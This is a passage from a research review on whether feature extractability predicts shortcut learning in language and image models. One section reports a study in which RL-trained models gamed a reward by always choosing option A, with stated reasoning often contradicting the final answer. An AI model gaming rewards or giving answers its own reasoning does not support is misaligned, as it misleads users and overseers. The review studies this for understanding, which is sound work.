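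The ratio's correlation has the expected sign for every model. The ratio is a much better predictor than the spurious feature's description length only for T5, and for RoBERTa the two are practically tied. The area under the curve agrees with description length for the four pretrained transformers, although it ranks T5 above BERT. For the GloVe model, the correlation disappears. That model learned only 11 of the 20 pairs and needed an s-only rate of 50% for most of those, which leaves almost no variation to predict.

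The final version keeps the same description lengths but replaces the threshold with the average test F-score over all seven s-only rates, which is simpler and doesn't force the outcome into seven steps. It also drops pairs for which a model trained on each feature separately could not reach at least 90% accuracy on both, which leaves 18 pairs for the transformers.

In the next table, asterisks mark correlations that the paper reports as statistically significant. A higher F-score means less reliance on the spurious feature, so correlations with the F-score have the opposite sign from those with the threshold.

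| Model | Target alone | Spurious feature alone | Ratio | Difference | Threshold instead of F-score: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72* | 0.65* | 0.79* | 0.96* | −0.79* |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80* | 0.83* | 0.81* | −0.71* |
| T5 | −0.91* | 0.04 | 0.57* | 0.73* | −0.55* |
| GPT-2 | −0.56* | 0.55* | 0.73* | 0.78* | −0.29 |
| GloVe LSTM | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.48 |

The hypothesis is about the ratio of the two description lengths, but their difference often does better, reaching 0.96 for BERT. Two of BERT's feature pairs show how the ratio and the difference can disagree. In a filler-gap pair, the spurious feature (sentence length) takes 28 bits and the target takes 443. In an agreement pair, the spurious feature (particular words) takes 12 bits and the target takes 181. The ratios are nearly equal, at 0.06 and 0.07, but the target takes 415 more bits than the spurious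 feature in the first pair and 169 more in the second. If the difference is the better guide, BERT should need more counterexamples for the filler-gap pair.

T5 is an exception to the claim that relative extractability explains a model's behavior better than either feature alone. For T5, the correlation with F-score is −0.91 for the target's description length, 0.57 for the ratio, and almost zero for the spurious feature's description length.

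GPT-2's result depends on how one measures the outcome. When the outcome is the threshold, the correlation falls from −0.50 with all 20 pairs to −0.29 in the final version, which isn't significant. The description lengths did not change, so the drop is probably due to the pairs missing from the final version. These are almost certainly two filler-gap pairs whose spurious feature is the number of the nouns. In BERT, that feature has a description length of 3,421 bits in one pair and 3,200 in the other, while no other spurious feature exceeds 319. A model can hardly rely on a feature it struggles to learn, so the outcome for these two pairs was easy to predict. Lovering and colleagues report that dropping them changes little, which is right for the average F-score (GPT-2's correlation goes from 0.80 to 0.73).

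They had good reason to drop the pairs whose spurious feature a model failed to learn even when trained on it directly. Ordinary accuracy would already show that such a feature is hard, so description length would be unnecessary. Among the remaining pairs, accuracy had no predictive power, because the models could learn nearly every feature almost perfectly in isolation.

### A rehearsal of fine-tuning

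Voita and Titov froze the language model and trained only the probe. Lovering and colleagues used the same online code but trained the classifier "without freezing any parameters". Their code length therefore measures how quickly BERT learns a feature when fine-tuned on that feature alone.

Measuring description length with a few short fine-tuning runs can still give a forecast, because it requires only the pretrained model and labeled examples of the two features. These short runs should resemble the real fine-tuning run more than a frozen probe does. They may also detect features that become easy to extract after a little training but would seem hard to extract with a frozen probe.

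Probes find grammar in BERT's frozen representations, yet the fine-tuned model ignores it. Measuring description length with unfrozen weights limits how well the result explains this, because the measure can't show how readable the feature was before the weights began to change. Lovering and colleagues conclude that probing classifiers can measure a pretrained representation's inductive biases, but they give no correlations for frozen probes, so this part of the conclusion goes beyond the experiment. The limit is clearer in the number task, where the LSTM has had no pretraining and so has no pretrained representation to probe. Description length there captures an inductive bias of the learner, which is what Kharitonov and Chaabouni propose it to measure in networks that they train from scratch.

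### The same contrast in the forecast and in the test

The substitute for the missing t-only sentences raises a more serious problem. The target's description length reflects how many examples a model needs to tell "both" sentences from s-only ones. The model must learn the same distinction when s-only examples enter the fine-tuning data, and the threshold measures how many of them it needed. Some correlation between the two measures is almost guaranteed, whether or not the features compete.

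For T5, the experiment may show little more than that a distinction slow to learn on its own is also slow to learn in a mixed training set. In the final version, the threshold correlates with the target feature's description length (0.81) but hardly at all with the spurious feature's (−0.03).

BERT and RoBERTa provide better evidence. Their spurious features' description lengths measure how hard it is to tell s-only sentences from "neither" sentences, and fine-tuning never rewards that distinction because both groups have the label 0. Yet both models tend to need more counterexamples when the distinction is easier. The correlation between the spurious feature's description length and the threshold is −0.63 for BERT and −0.69 for RoBERTa. The overlap between forecast and test can't explain this. RoBERTa's forecast depends almost entirely on the spurious feature, since the target feature's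 description length has a correlation of only 0.04 with the threshold.

Lovering and colleagues checked their stand-in on the number task, where t-only sequences exist. The stand-in and the direct measurement put the four features in the same order, though the direct measurement was 53% longer for matching first and last numbers. This supports using the stand-in to estimate difficulty, at least for ranking features, but does not remove the overlap. In an appendix, they acknowledge that they could have used t-only sentences for the agreement templates, and that doing so would have strengthened the argument.

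The stand-in can also measure something easier than the rule. When the competitor is agreement with the nearest noun, every sentence in the "both" and s-only groups has a verb that agrees with the noun just before it, so the verb agrees with the subject exactly when the subject and that noun have the same number. For example, "The piano teacher of the lawyer wounds the handyman" belongs to "both", and "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is s-only. In the simpler templates, which have only these two nouns before the verb, a classifier could separate the groups by comparing the nouns, without using the verb. BERT's 113 bits for the target may partly reflect this shortcut.

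### How much weight the result can bear

Eighteen or 20 pairs is a small sample. With 18 pairs, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.92 for a rank correlation of 0.79, and about 0.14 to 0.82 for one of 0.57. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the pairs aren't independent. Nine of the 20 use the filler-gap rule, and pairs for the same rule share much of their sentence structure. The templates also produce cleaner text than real training sets, with only one spurious feature, which the designers know about.

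RoBERTa's description lengths also need some caution. They range from 8 to 21 bits across all targets, compared with 93 to 443 for BERT. With totals this small, a difference of one or two bits in the early blocks, where the classifier is close to guessing, can noticeably change a ratio.

In the number task, overfitting made some codes longer than the uniform code. The area under the loss curve is a partial check on this problem because it comes from a single run on all the training data and so has no tiny early blocks. It gave similar results for the transformers, with correlations between the ratio and the average F-score ranging from 0.64 for GPT-2 to 0.84 for T5.

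The correlation across pairs shows that BERT tends to need less counterevidence as the ratio rises, but a forecast for any one pair could still be wrong. A developer with one task would want to know how often a ratio above 1 means that the model will use the target feature without any counterexamples. The learning curves suggest that this usually happens, but the paper gives no error rate for the rule. For BERT, 7 of the 20 pairs have a ratio above 1, and two of those are the pairs with the very hard spurious feature.

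Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown causation. They count a model as using a feature when its predictions agree with that feature, and they did not intervene on either. Another property of a feature, such as how often it mattered in pretraining, could make it both quick to learn and likely to be the one the model uses. They propose first training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make grammatical features easier to extract, then testing whether the fine-tuned model uses them more.

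Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) later used the ratio in *MultiContrievers* as a warning sign for retrievers, models that turn documents and queries into vectors in order to find matching text. They trained a retriever from each of 25 copies of BERT that Google had pretrained with different random seeds, then probed for the gender and occupation of people in biographies. Gender was easier to extract than occupation, but by a smaller factor in the retrievers than in the original copies. They inferred that the retrievers should be slightly less likely to use gender as a shortcut for occupation.

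Their results show two limits of such inferences. How easily a feature could be extracted varied widely among the 25 original copies, so a description length measured on one BERT may not hold for one pretrained with another seed. And when Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed the gender information from the retrievers' vectors, the difference in performance between queries about men and queries about women remained. They conclude that the difference came from the queries or the documents, not from the gender information in the vectors, although that information was easy to extract.

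## Does the pattern hold for other language tasks and for reinforcement learning?

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned their models on sentences with correct labels. Developers also tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a text, the text is given a numerical score called a reward, and the model's weights are adjusted to make highly rewarded texts more likely. Cruz and colleagues tested the same prediction under this kind of training. In their small models, relative extractability was again associated with reliance on the target feature, although the models often failed on prompts that contained only the target feature.

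### Rewards for positive and negative text

They used a small version of GPT-2 that already had some extra training on film reviews, because the original GPT-2 tends to write positive text. Each prompt was 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a film review, usually with a short prefix that carried the features. The model continued the text for 48 tokens, and a separate classifier scored how positive the result was. Positive text earned a high reward if the prompt had the target feature, and negative text earned one if it didn't. They trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that keeps each update to the model small.

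In one task, the prefix is a rating, and the model should write positive text if the rating is at least 6 out of 10. In the ambiguous training set, the word "review" follows every high rating and no low rating. A model that relies on the word instead of the rating will write positive text after "3/10 review:" and earn a low reward.

The table lists the six tasks, with description lengths in bits, averaged over five probe runs. The last column gives the s-only rate the model needed in training before it earned high rewards on s-only test prompts.

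| Target feature | Spurious feature | Target (bits) | Spurious (bits) | Relative extractability | S-only rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating of 6/10 or more | Word "review" after the rating | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Article "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign (after any hash sign) | Hash sign | 127 | 169 | 1.33 | 0% |
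| Dollar sign (before any hash sign) | Hash sign | 107 | 169 | 1.58 | 0% |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | 0% |

When the GPT-2 models were trained without s-only prompts, their average reward on conflict prompts rose with relative extractability. This result avoids part of the objection to the grammar experiments, that the forecast and the test both depended on telling "both" from s-only sentences. Here, that overlap can't explain why the forecast worked.

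The sample is small, though. The tasks at the top and bottom of the table use the same two features in swapped roles, and the two dollar-sign tasks differ only in the position of the sign. Cruz and colleagues designed the number of spaces to be practically impossible to extract, so the outcomes at both ends were easy to guess. The four tasks in between are a harder test, and their s-only rates follow the predicted order. But the ratios 0.57 and 0.65 each have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the order of those two tasks could be due to chance.

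### High rewards without the target

A model that relies on the target should also write positive text for t-only prompts, but whether it did depended on the task. When the target was the hyphen, the model earned high rewards on t-only prompts even without counterexamples. In the rating task, unlike most of the others, the reward on t-only prompts rose with the s-only rate. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the rating task may be the only one in which both features correspond to particular tokens at fixed positions in all four groups of prompts.

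In the space-counting task, a high reward on s-only prompts can be misleading. The model earned a high reward on them when half of the training prompts were s-only, but this is the task where reward on "both" prompts collapsed at high s-only rates, probably because the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. When half of the training prompts are s-only, three quarters of all training prompts call for negative text. A model that always writes negative text earns a high reward on all of those, so its success on s-only prompts is not evidence that it learned the target. Lovering and colleagues also saw errors rise at high s-only rates, but much less. One explanation Cruz and colleagues offer is that reinforcement learning is less likely than supervised fine-tuning to find the best policy.

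They also discarded every run in which the model failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, since they took this to mean that training had not converged. They consider this normal practice but don't report how many runs they discarded. The rule is also biased, because it removes models that always write positive text and keeps models that always write negative text, which could inflate the s-only results at high s-only rates. I worry less about the main result because it includes t-only prompts, on which a model that always writes negative text does badly.

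### Larger and newer models

The pattern also appeared in four tasks about toxic text, with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42, and in the larger GPT-2 model on the sentiment tasks. For the larger model, Cruz and colleagues reused the small model's description lengths because they lacked the hardware to compute new ones. This weakens the test, because the ratio for the same pair of features can differ a lot between models, as it did between BERT and GPT-2 for the piano-teacher sentences.

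They also trained a small transformer from scratch on a version of the number task in which it had to write five digits in increasing order if the prompt contained the target and in decreasing order if not. The ratios were 1.01, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.29, more evenly spread than in the original task. With the easiest target, the presence of a 1, the model earned more than 90% of the possible reward at an s-only rate of 10%. With the hardest, matching first and last digits, it needed far more counterexamples, and when there were many, its reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply.

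As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on a newer model with a measure of extractability. The nearest test, which has no such measure, is *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). In it, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar turned 1,266 school math problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. They trained Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with rewards for correct choices, then tested them on 135 problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and had 31% accuracy, compared with 26% and 82% after training on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely used the shortcut.

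A model can choose A without reading the problem, so any measure of extractability would presumably rate the position as much easier to extract than the correct answer. We would then predict that every model learns to choose A, which is wrong for the larger Qwen2.5 models unless the correct answer is also very easy for them to extract.

Many of the models that chose A could still do the math. For Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found that in 66% of test answers the written reasoning supported the correct option but the model chose another. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave 19%. The training schedule may have contributed to this. The models first learned to answer with a letter alone, then to give the letter before the reasoning, and in the last stage to reason first. In the early stages they had to choose before working anything out,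 when the position was the easier guide.

An agent's earlier training can also affect which features it relies on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents on either one goal or two different goals in succession. Each goal was an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and its color and shape were equally good guides to it. When the agents later chose between new objects, shape influenced them more than color did. They were still drawn to features of the first goal after training on the second, and if the two goals shared a feature, they learned less about the second goal's other feature. Reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young predicted these preferences from the sequence of goals, not from probes. A description length measured before training on the first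 goal would miss such effects, although one measured before training on the second might capture some of them.

### Gender as a shortcut

A model that predicts people's occupations may use their gender as a shortcut. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested whether models in which gender is easier to read out make more biased decisions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from short biographies, and separately to resolve coreference. The coreference test pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy" with the same sentence using "he". In each pair, one pronoun fits the stereotype about who does which job. They measured bias by how much better the model does on the stereotypical sentences.

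They altered the training data in several ways to get models with different amounts of bias, for example by adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped. They then measured compression (the uniform code's length divided by the online code's), which is higher when gender is easier to extract. Because they probed the models after fine-tuning, their results can show whether extractability goes along with bias, but not whether it can forecast bias.

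In coreference, compression and bias were closely related on most measures. A linear fit on compression explained 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and other sentences, 78% to 84% on six other measures of bias, and at most 22% on the remaining three. But the models fall into two clusters. Those with gender-swapped training data had compressions of about 1.5 and gaps of about 2.4 points, while the others had compressions of about 2 and gaps of about 7. The close fit may mostly reflect the difference between these clusters.

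Probing the pretrained model would have given no warning, because an occupation's stereotypical gender became readable only during fine-tuning. Its compression was 0.96 before fine-tuning, which means that the online code was longer than the uniform code, and 1.98 after ordinary fine-tuning.

In the biography task, compression accounted for at most 35% of the variation in any measure of bias. The table shows one measure, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the model recognizes women than men in that occupation. For the last column, Orgad and colleagues froze each fine-tuned model and trained a new final classifier on the original, unbalanced biographies.

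| Change to the training data | Compression of gender | Bias after fine-tuning | Bias with new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Repeat biographies of the rarer gender in each occupation | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drop biographies of the more common gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Remove first names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping biographies more than halved the bias but barely changed how easily a probe could read out gender, and most of the bias came back with the new classifier. Orgad and colleagues conclude that high compression can reveal superficial debiasing. With the new classifier, compression was more strongly linked to all but one measure of bias, though the final bias values in the table follow compression only roughly.

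They also left RoBERTa frozen and trained only a classifier on the balanced biographies. The same measure of bias was 0.15, although gender was exactly as easy to read out as in the pretrained model. So an easily readable feature can have little effect on decisions if it doesn't help predict the label in the classifier's training data.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues repeated these experiments with another way of removing gender and got equivalent results. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found this kind of gender bias in newer models (Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral), and it was mostly stronger in sentences where the pronoun could refer to more than one person. This finding is about the models' answers, not how easily a probe can read out gender.

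The retrievers that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained showed the link only on some queries. On two large collections of search queries, the compression of gender did not correlate with how well a retriever ranked documents. It correlated strongly on queries that specify a gender, such as a question about the first female prime minister of Finland, but not at all on queries about people with no gender specified.

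Removing gender from the vectors lowered performance on the gendered queries by 5 points and left it unchanged on the neutral ones, so the retrievers had been using gender where the question called for it. Performance fell equally for queries about men and about women, so the gap between them remained. Training may explain the difference from the biography task. In the biographies, only 15% of software engineers are women, so gender helps to predict the occupation label. A retriever is trained without such labels, to match passages from the same document.

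### Forecasting a score

Gender's compression was little help in predicting a retriever's overall performance. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, had more success by combining several probes to predict how well a model would score on a task after fine-tuning. Their 25 models were RoBERTa, four similar models, and 20 damaged versions made by training four of these five further on scrambled text.

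They trained probes for seven properties of sentences, such as tense or the depth of the grammatical structure, on each of a model's 12 layers, which gave 84 accuracies per model. For each of six tasks, they then fitted a linear regression to predict the fine-tuned score from three of these accuracies. Using the best three reduced the error by 42% to 81% compared with using random numbers as inputs. Fine-tuning for the six tasks took about 30 GPU hours, while probing took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 CPU hours.

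Some of this success probably comes from selection. There are 95,284 ways to choose three of the 84 accuracies, and Zhu and colleagues reported the best choice for each task. With only 25 models to predict, some choices will fit well by luck. When they repeated the analysis with a third of the probing data, the errors shrank by about as much as before, but only 2 of the 18 selected probes were the same. The regression may also mainly measure how badly a model is damaged.

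Even a perfect forecast of the score wouldn't show which feature a model uses, because after ambiguous training, models that rely on different features can get the same score on ordinary test data. The properties probed for the regression also need not be related to the features that predict the label. For example, one of the six tasks is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Of the seven properties, tense gave the best single-property forecast for this task, even though it doesn't determine whether the questions have the same meaning. This is probably because a model that encodes tense well is a better model in general.

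The most closely related recent studies also predict how well a model will perform, not which feature it will rely on. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts how Qwen2.5-7B will score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, after fine-tuning on a given dataset. It uses 14 statistics of the dataset and 10 measurements from a trial run of 100 training steps. On 370 held-out runs, 95% of the predictions were within 3 percentage points of the actual score. The trial run resembles Lovering and colleagues' measurement of description length, which also involved briefly training the whole model.

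Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, used the internal representations of a partly trained OLMo 3 model to predict which problems it would solve. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a linear probe averaged 0.58 over six benchmarks, while a small transformer that reads the model's successive layers averaged 0.79. The representations seem to contain information about whether the model will succeed, but a linear probe misses most of it.

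### Ambiguous prompts

A large language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Si and colleagues note that extending extractability to this case isn't straightforward. They used their prompts of 16 ambiguous examples to measure preferences directly in two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which had also been trained to follow instructions.

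Both versions generally labeled reviews by sentiment rather than by length, final punctuation or the presence of a word like "food". Neither showed a clear preference on toxic comments. The two versions differed on MultiNLI sentence pairs. The table gives the share of conflict items on which each followed the competing feature instead of entailment.

| Feature competing with entailment | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
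|---|---|---|
| Genre: government or telephone | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Genre: government or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Like BERT, the base model relied more on word overlap than on entailment, while the instruction-trained model did not. Instruction training may have caused this difference by exposing the model to similar tasks, but the two versions also had different pretraining data.

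Counterexamples had less influence than one would expect from the fine-tuning experiments. Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fit only the competing feature. For word overlap, this raised the instruction-trained model's agreement from 39% to only 52%. For government against fiction, it raised agreement from 29% to 66%. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that name the genres raised it further, to 96%. Si and colleagues suggest that the model may partly recognize tasks it already knows instead of learning a rule from the examples. If so, the s-only rate would be a poor guide to what a model does with a prompt.

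No one seems to have repeated this design on newer models. The closest result is in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), which gave GPT-4 examples that fit both a simple and a more complex logical function of the inputs. On new inputs where the two functions disagree, GPT-4 followed the simple one. It followed the complex function when the examples fit only that one, so its preference for the simple function was not due to an inability to learn the other. "Simple" here describes the functions themselves, and a function that is simpler to write down may not be easier for a model to compute.

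## Does ease of readout predict which cue an image model uses?

Many image experiments train a network from random weights, so any forecast of which cue it will use has to come from the untrained network. This can work because random filters respond differently to a red square and a blue one, and a linear probe can learn to tell the responses apart. Hermann and Lampinen tested whether networks end up favoring the features that a probe decodes best before training.

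### Color, shape and texture

Each Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colors and one of ten textures, randomly rotated and placed. There are 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images. The experiments also used the images of large letters made of small ones. The models were AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard convolutional networks for recognizing images. The table shows what a linear probe could read from these networks before they were trained.

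| Images | Network and layer | Readout from the untrained network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | Color perfect, then shape, then texture | 14.3% |
| Trifeature | AlexNet, fully connected layers | Same order, all three less accurate | 14.3% |
| Trifeature | ResNet-50, upper layers | Color perfect, then shape, then texture | 14.3% |
| Letters | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | Shape and texture both above 60% | 4.3% |
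| Letters | AlexNet, fully connected layers | Lower, but above guessing | 4.3% |
| Letters | ResNet-50, before the final pooling step | Shape and texture both about 25% | 4.3% |
| Letters | ResNet-50, after the final pooling step | Slightly lower | 4.3% |

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on 4,900 Trifeature images in which two features predicted the label perfectly and the third varied freely. They froze each network and trained probes on images in which all three features varied independently. The probes decoded color almost perfectly and shape much less well when those two features had competed in training, and decoded shape better than texture when those two had competed. This held for both networks and matches the order in the untrained networks.

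Training could make the other feature harder to read than before, although that feature predicted every label. After AlexNet was trained on images where color and shape went together, a probe read shape less accurately from the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer than it had before training. Texture also became harder to read from the last convolutional layer after training on images where texture and shape went together.

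The evidence comes from only two pairs of features, and random guessing would get both right one time in four. It also comes from probes rather than the networks' own outputs.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images where one feature determined the label and another agreed with the label only some of the time. The second feature usually became harder to read than in the untrained network, by about the same amount whether the agreement was weak or fairly strong. It became slightly easier to read only when it agreed with the label in 90% of cases.

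### An easy cue against a more reliable one

They studied this trade-off more directly with 32-bit inputs and a small fully connected network. The first 16 bits contained an easy feature, which a linear classifier can compute. The other 16 contained a hard feature, which depends on whether exactly one of two bits is 1 and which no linear classifier can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50% to 100%. They measured the network's reliance on each feature by testing it on inputs where the other feature carried no information.

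The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was barely predictive. But once the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it instead, even though the hard feature still matched the label more often. Before training, a probe could read the easy feature from the network with about 75% accuracy, but could read the hard one only at chance. After training, a probe could recover the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and a nonlinear probe did little better.

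When the easy feature matched only 65% of the time, the network still learned it first, then used it less as it learned the hard one. Ease of readout therefore predicted which feature the network learned first, but its final preference also depended on how reliable the features were.

### Predictivity and availability

In these tests, the experimenters could not change how easy a given feature was. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied ease and reliability separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They call a feature's reliability its predictivity, and they use "availability" for the ease of access that makes a network use a feature more than its statistics would justify.

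Each example has a label y of −1 or +1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut (the spurious feature) and $z_c$ for the core (the target feature). The numbers follow a normal distribution centered on the label's side of zero:

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \Big|\, y \sim \mathcal N\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right), \qquad \rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

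Predictivity, $\rho_i$, is the chance that the sign of the number gives the right label. It is 0.9 if the center lies 1.28 standard deviations from zero, and 0.85 if it lies 1.04 away.

The network's input combines these two numbers into a vector of 100 numbers, $x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$, where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions. Raising the amplification $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut take up more of the input without making it more reliable. Passing a feature through several layers of a random network also changes its availability, because the trained network then has to undo those layers.

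To measure reliance, the experimenters had the trained network label a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

With answers $\hat y$ coded as 0 or 1, the reliance score runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core to 1 for one that uses only the shortcut. Even an ideal classifier gives the shortcut some weight if the shortcut carries information that the core lacks, so shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the ideal classifier's.

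The core feature's predictivity was always 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on whichever feature was amplified more. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature. This bias was larger in deeper networks, and clearly larger in networks with a nonlinear activation function than in linear ones. Networks also relied less on a feature buried under more random layers than on one buried under fewer.

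### Birds and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues then used pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's color encoded one of the two numbers and its area determined that number's availability. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times its base size of 400 pixels, the network relied on it more than on the square, even when the circle was less predictive. This could explain why image classifiers often use the background, which usually covers more pixels than the object.

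For more natural images they used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. As they raised the background's predictivity while keeping the bird's at 0.99, the network's accuracy on conflict images dropped much more than an ideal classifier's would have. They also used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the competing feature. The network was again too sensitive to the competing feature.

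They conclude that the background and the smile are more available than the features that define the labels. They infer this availability from the network's behavior, so it explains which features the network used but does not forecast them. Their next experiment is closer to a forecast, because they guessed which changes would make the background less available and then trained networks on the altered images. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background, removing its color, blurring it and adding noise all made the networks rely more on the bird.

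The same manipulations had similar effects on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and then frozen except for a new final classifier. Pretraining also helped overall. However, the manipulations test only the direction of the change and do not give separate numbers for the bird and the background to compare before training.

### Learning speed and the neural tangent kernel

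The neural tangent kernel offers such a number. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another, and for infinitely wide networks it is the fixed kernel mentioned earlier. Applied to all pairs of training examples, it gives a matrix with eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs over the training set, and the network learns each pattern at its own speed. If training minimizes the squared error, the error that remains at time t along pattern i is

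$$\langle v_i, \mathcal Y - f_t \rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\, \langle v_i, \mathcal Y\rangle$$

where $\mathcal Y$ holds the true labels, $f_t$ the network's outputs and η the learning rate. For example, suppose one pattern has eigenvalue 10 and another has eigenvalue 1. When ηt reaches 0.3, 5% of the error along the first pattern is left, and 74% along the second.

Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to analyze a network with one hidden layer. They proved that a linear network has no bias towards the more available feature, but a network with ReLU activations is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and $\mu$. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core with 0.9 once the shortcut's amplification is about 24% greater (1.28 / 1.04). This figure should not be taken literally, because the proof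 assumes an infinitely wide network and very tight clusters of data, and it replaces the kernel with an approximation. The difference between the features also appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object that real data are not tightly clustered, and that the spread matters. They analyze a linear network on data that fall into clusters, where cluster k has a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, a center $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$. In a biased dataset, most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the centers are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k, and the size of that direction's weight in the fully trained network, are

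$$\lambda_k = \sum_j \pi_j \sigma_j^2 + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{\sum_j \pi_j \sigma_j^2 + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2}$$

Both increase with the cluster's share, so the network learns the directions of large clusters faster and gives them more weight in the end. The example below compares a cluster with 45% of the data to one with 5%, when both centers have length 1.

| Average variance | Eigenvalue, large cluster | Eigenvalue, small cluster | Final weight, large cluster | Final weight, small cluster |
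|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.051 | 0.998 | 0.980 |

With widely spread clusters, the large cluster's direction is learned only 1.4 times as fast as the small cluster's but ends up with 6.5 times the weight. With tight clusters, it is learned almost nine times as fast, yet the final weights are nearly equal. Speed gives the right order in both cases but predicts the size of the effect poorly. Even the order can be wrong if the centers differ in length, because a longer center always raises the eigenvalue but, beyond a certain length, lowers the weight. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit the kernel's usefulness for judging a trained network.

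### Measuring availability on real images

To measure the availability of a feature, Lim and colleagues write down the label g (−1 or 1) that the feature would give each training image. They compute the kernel K for 500 random training images from the network's current weights, and check how well g lines up with the patterns that the network learns fastest:

$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\, \|K\|_F} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}} \left\langle v_i, \frac{g}{\|g\|} \right\rangle^2$$

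In the example with eigenvalues 10 and 1, a label that coincides with the fast pattern scores 0.995, and one that coincides with the slow pattern scores 0.0995.

They applied the measure to four biased datasets. Two consist of handwritten digits, where the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9 and the shortcut is the digit's color or a small patch in the corner. The other two are Waterbirds and CelebA, and this time the CelebA target is blond hair and the shortcut is gender. They trained a two-layer network on the digits and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet on the photographs. The last two columns give the availability of the shortcut label minus that of the true label after 1,000 training steps, over five runs, for two loss functions.

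| Dataset | Shortcut label | Agreement with the true label | Gap, cross-entropy loss | Gap, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | Digit color | 95% | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 |
| Patched digits | Patch in the corner | 95% | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird, if it is also on water | 98.7% | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 |
| CelebA | Blond, if also a woman | 99.1% | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |

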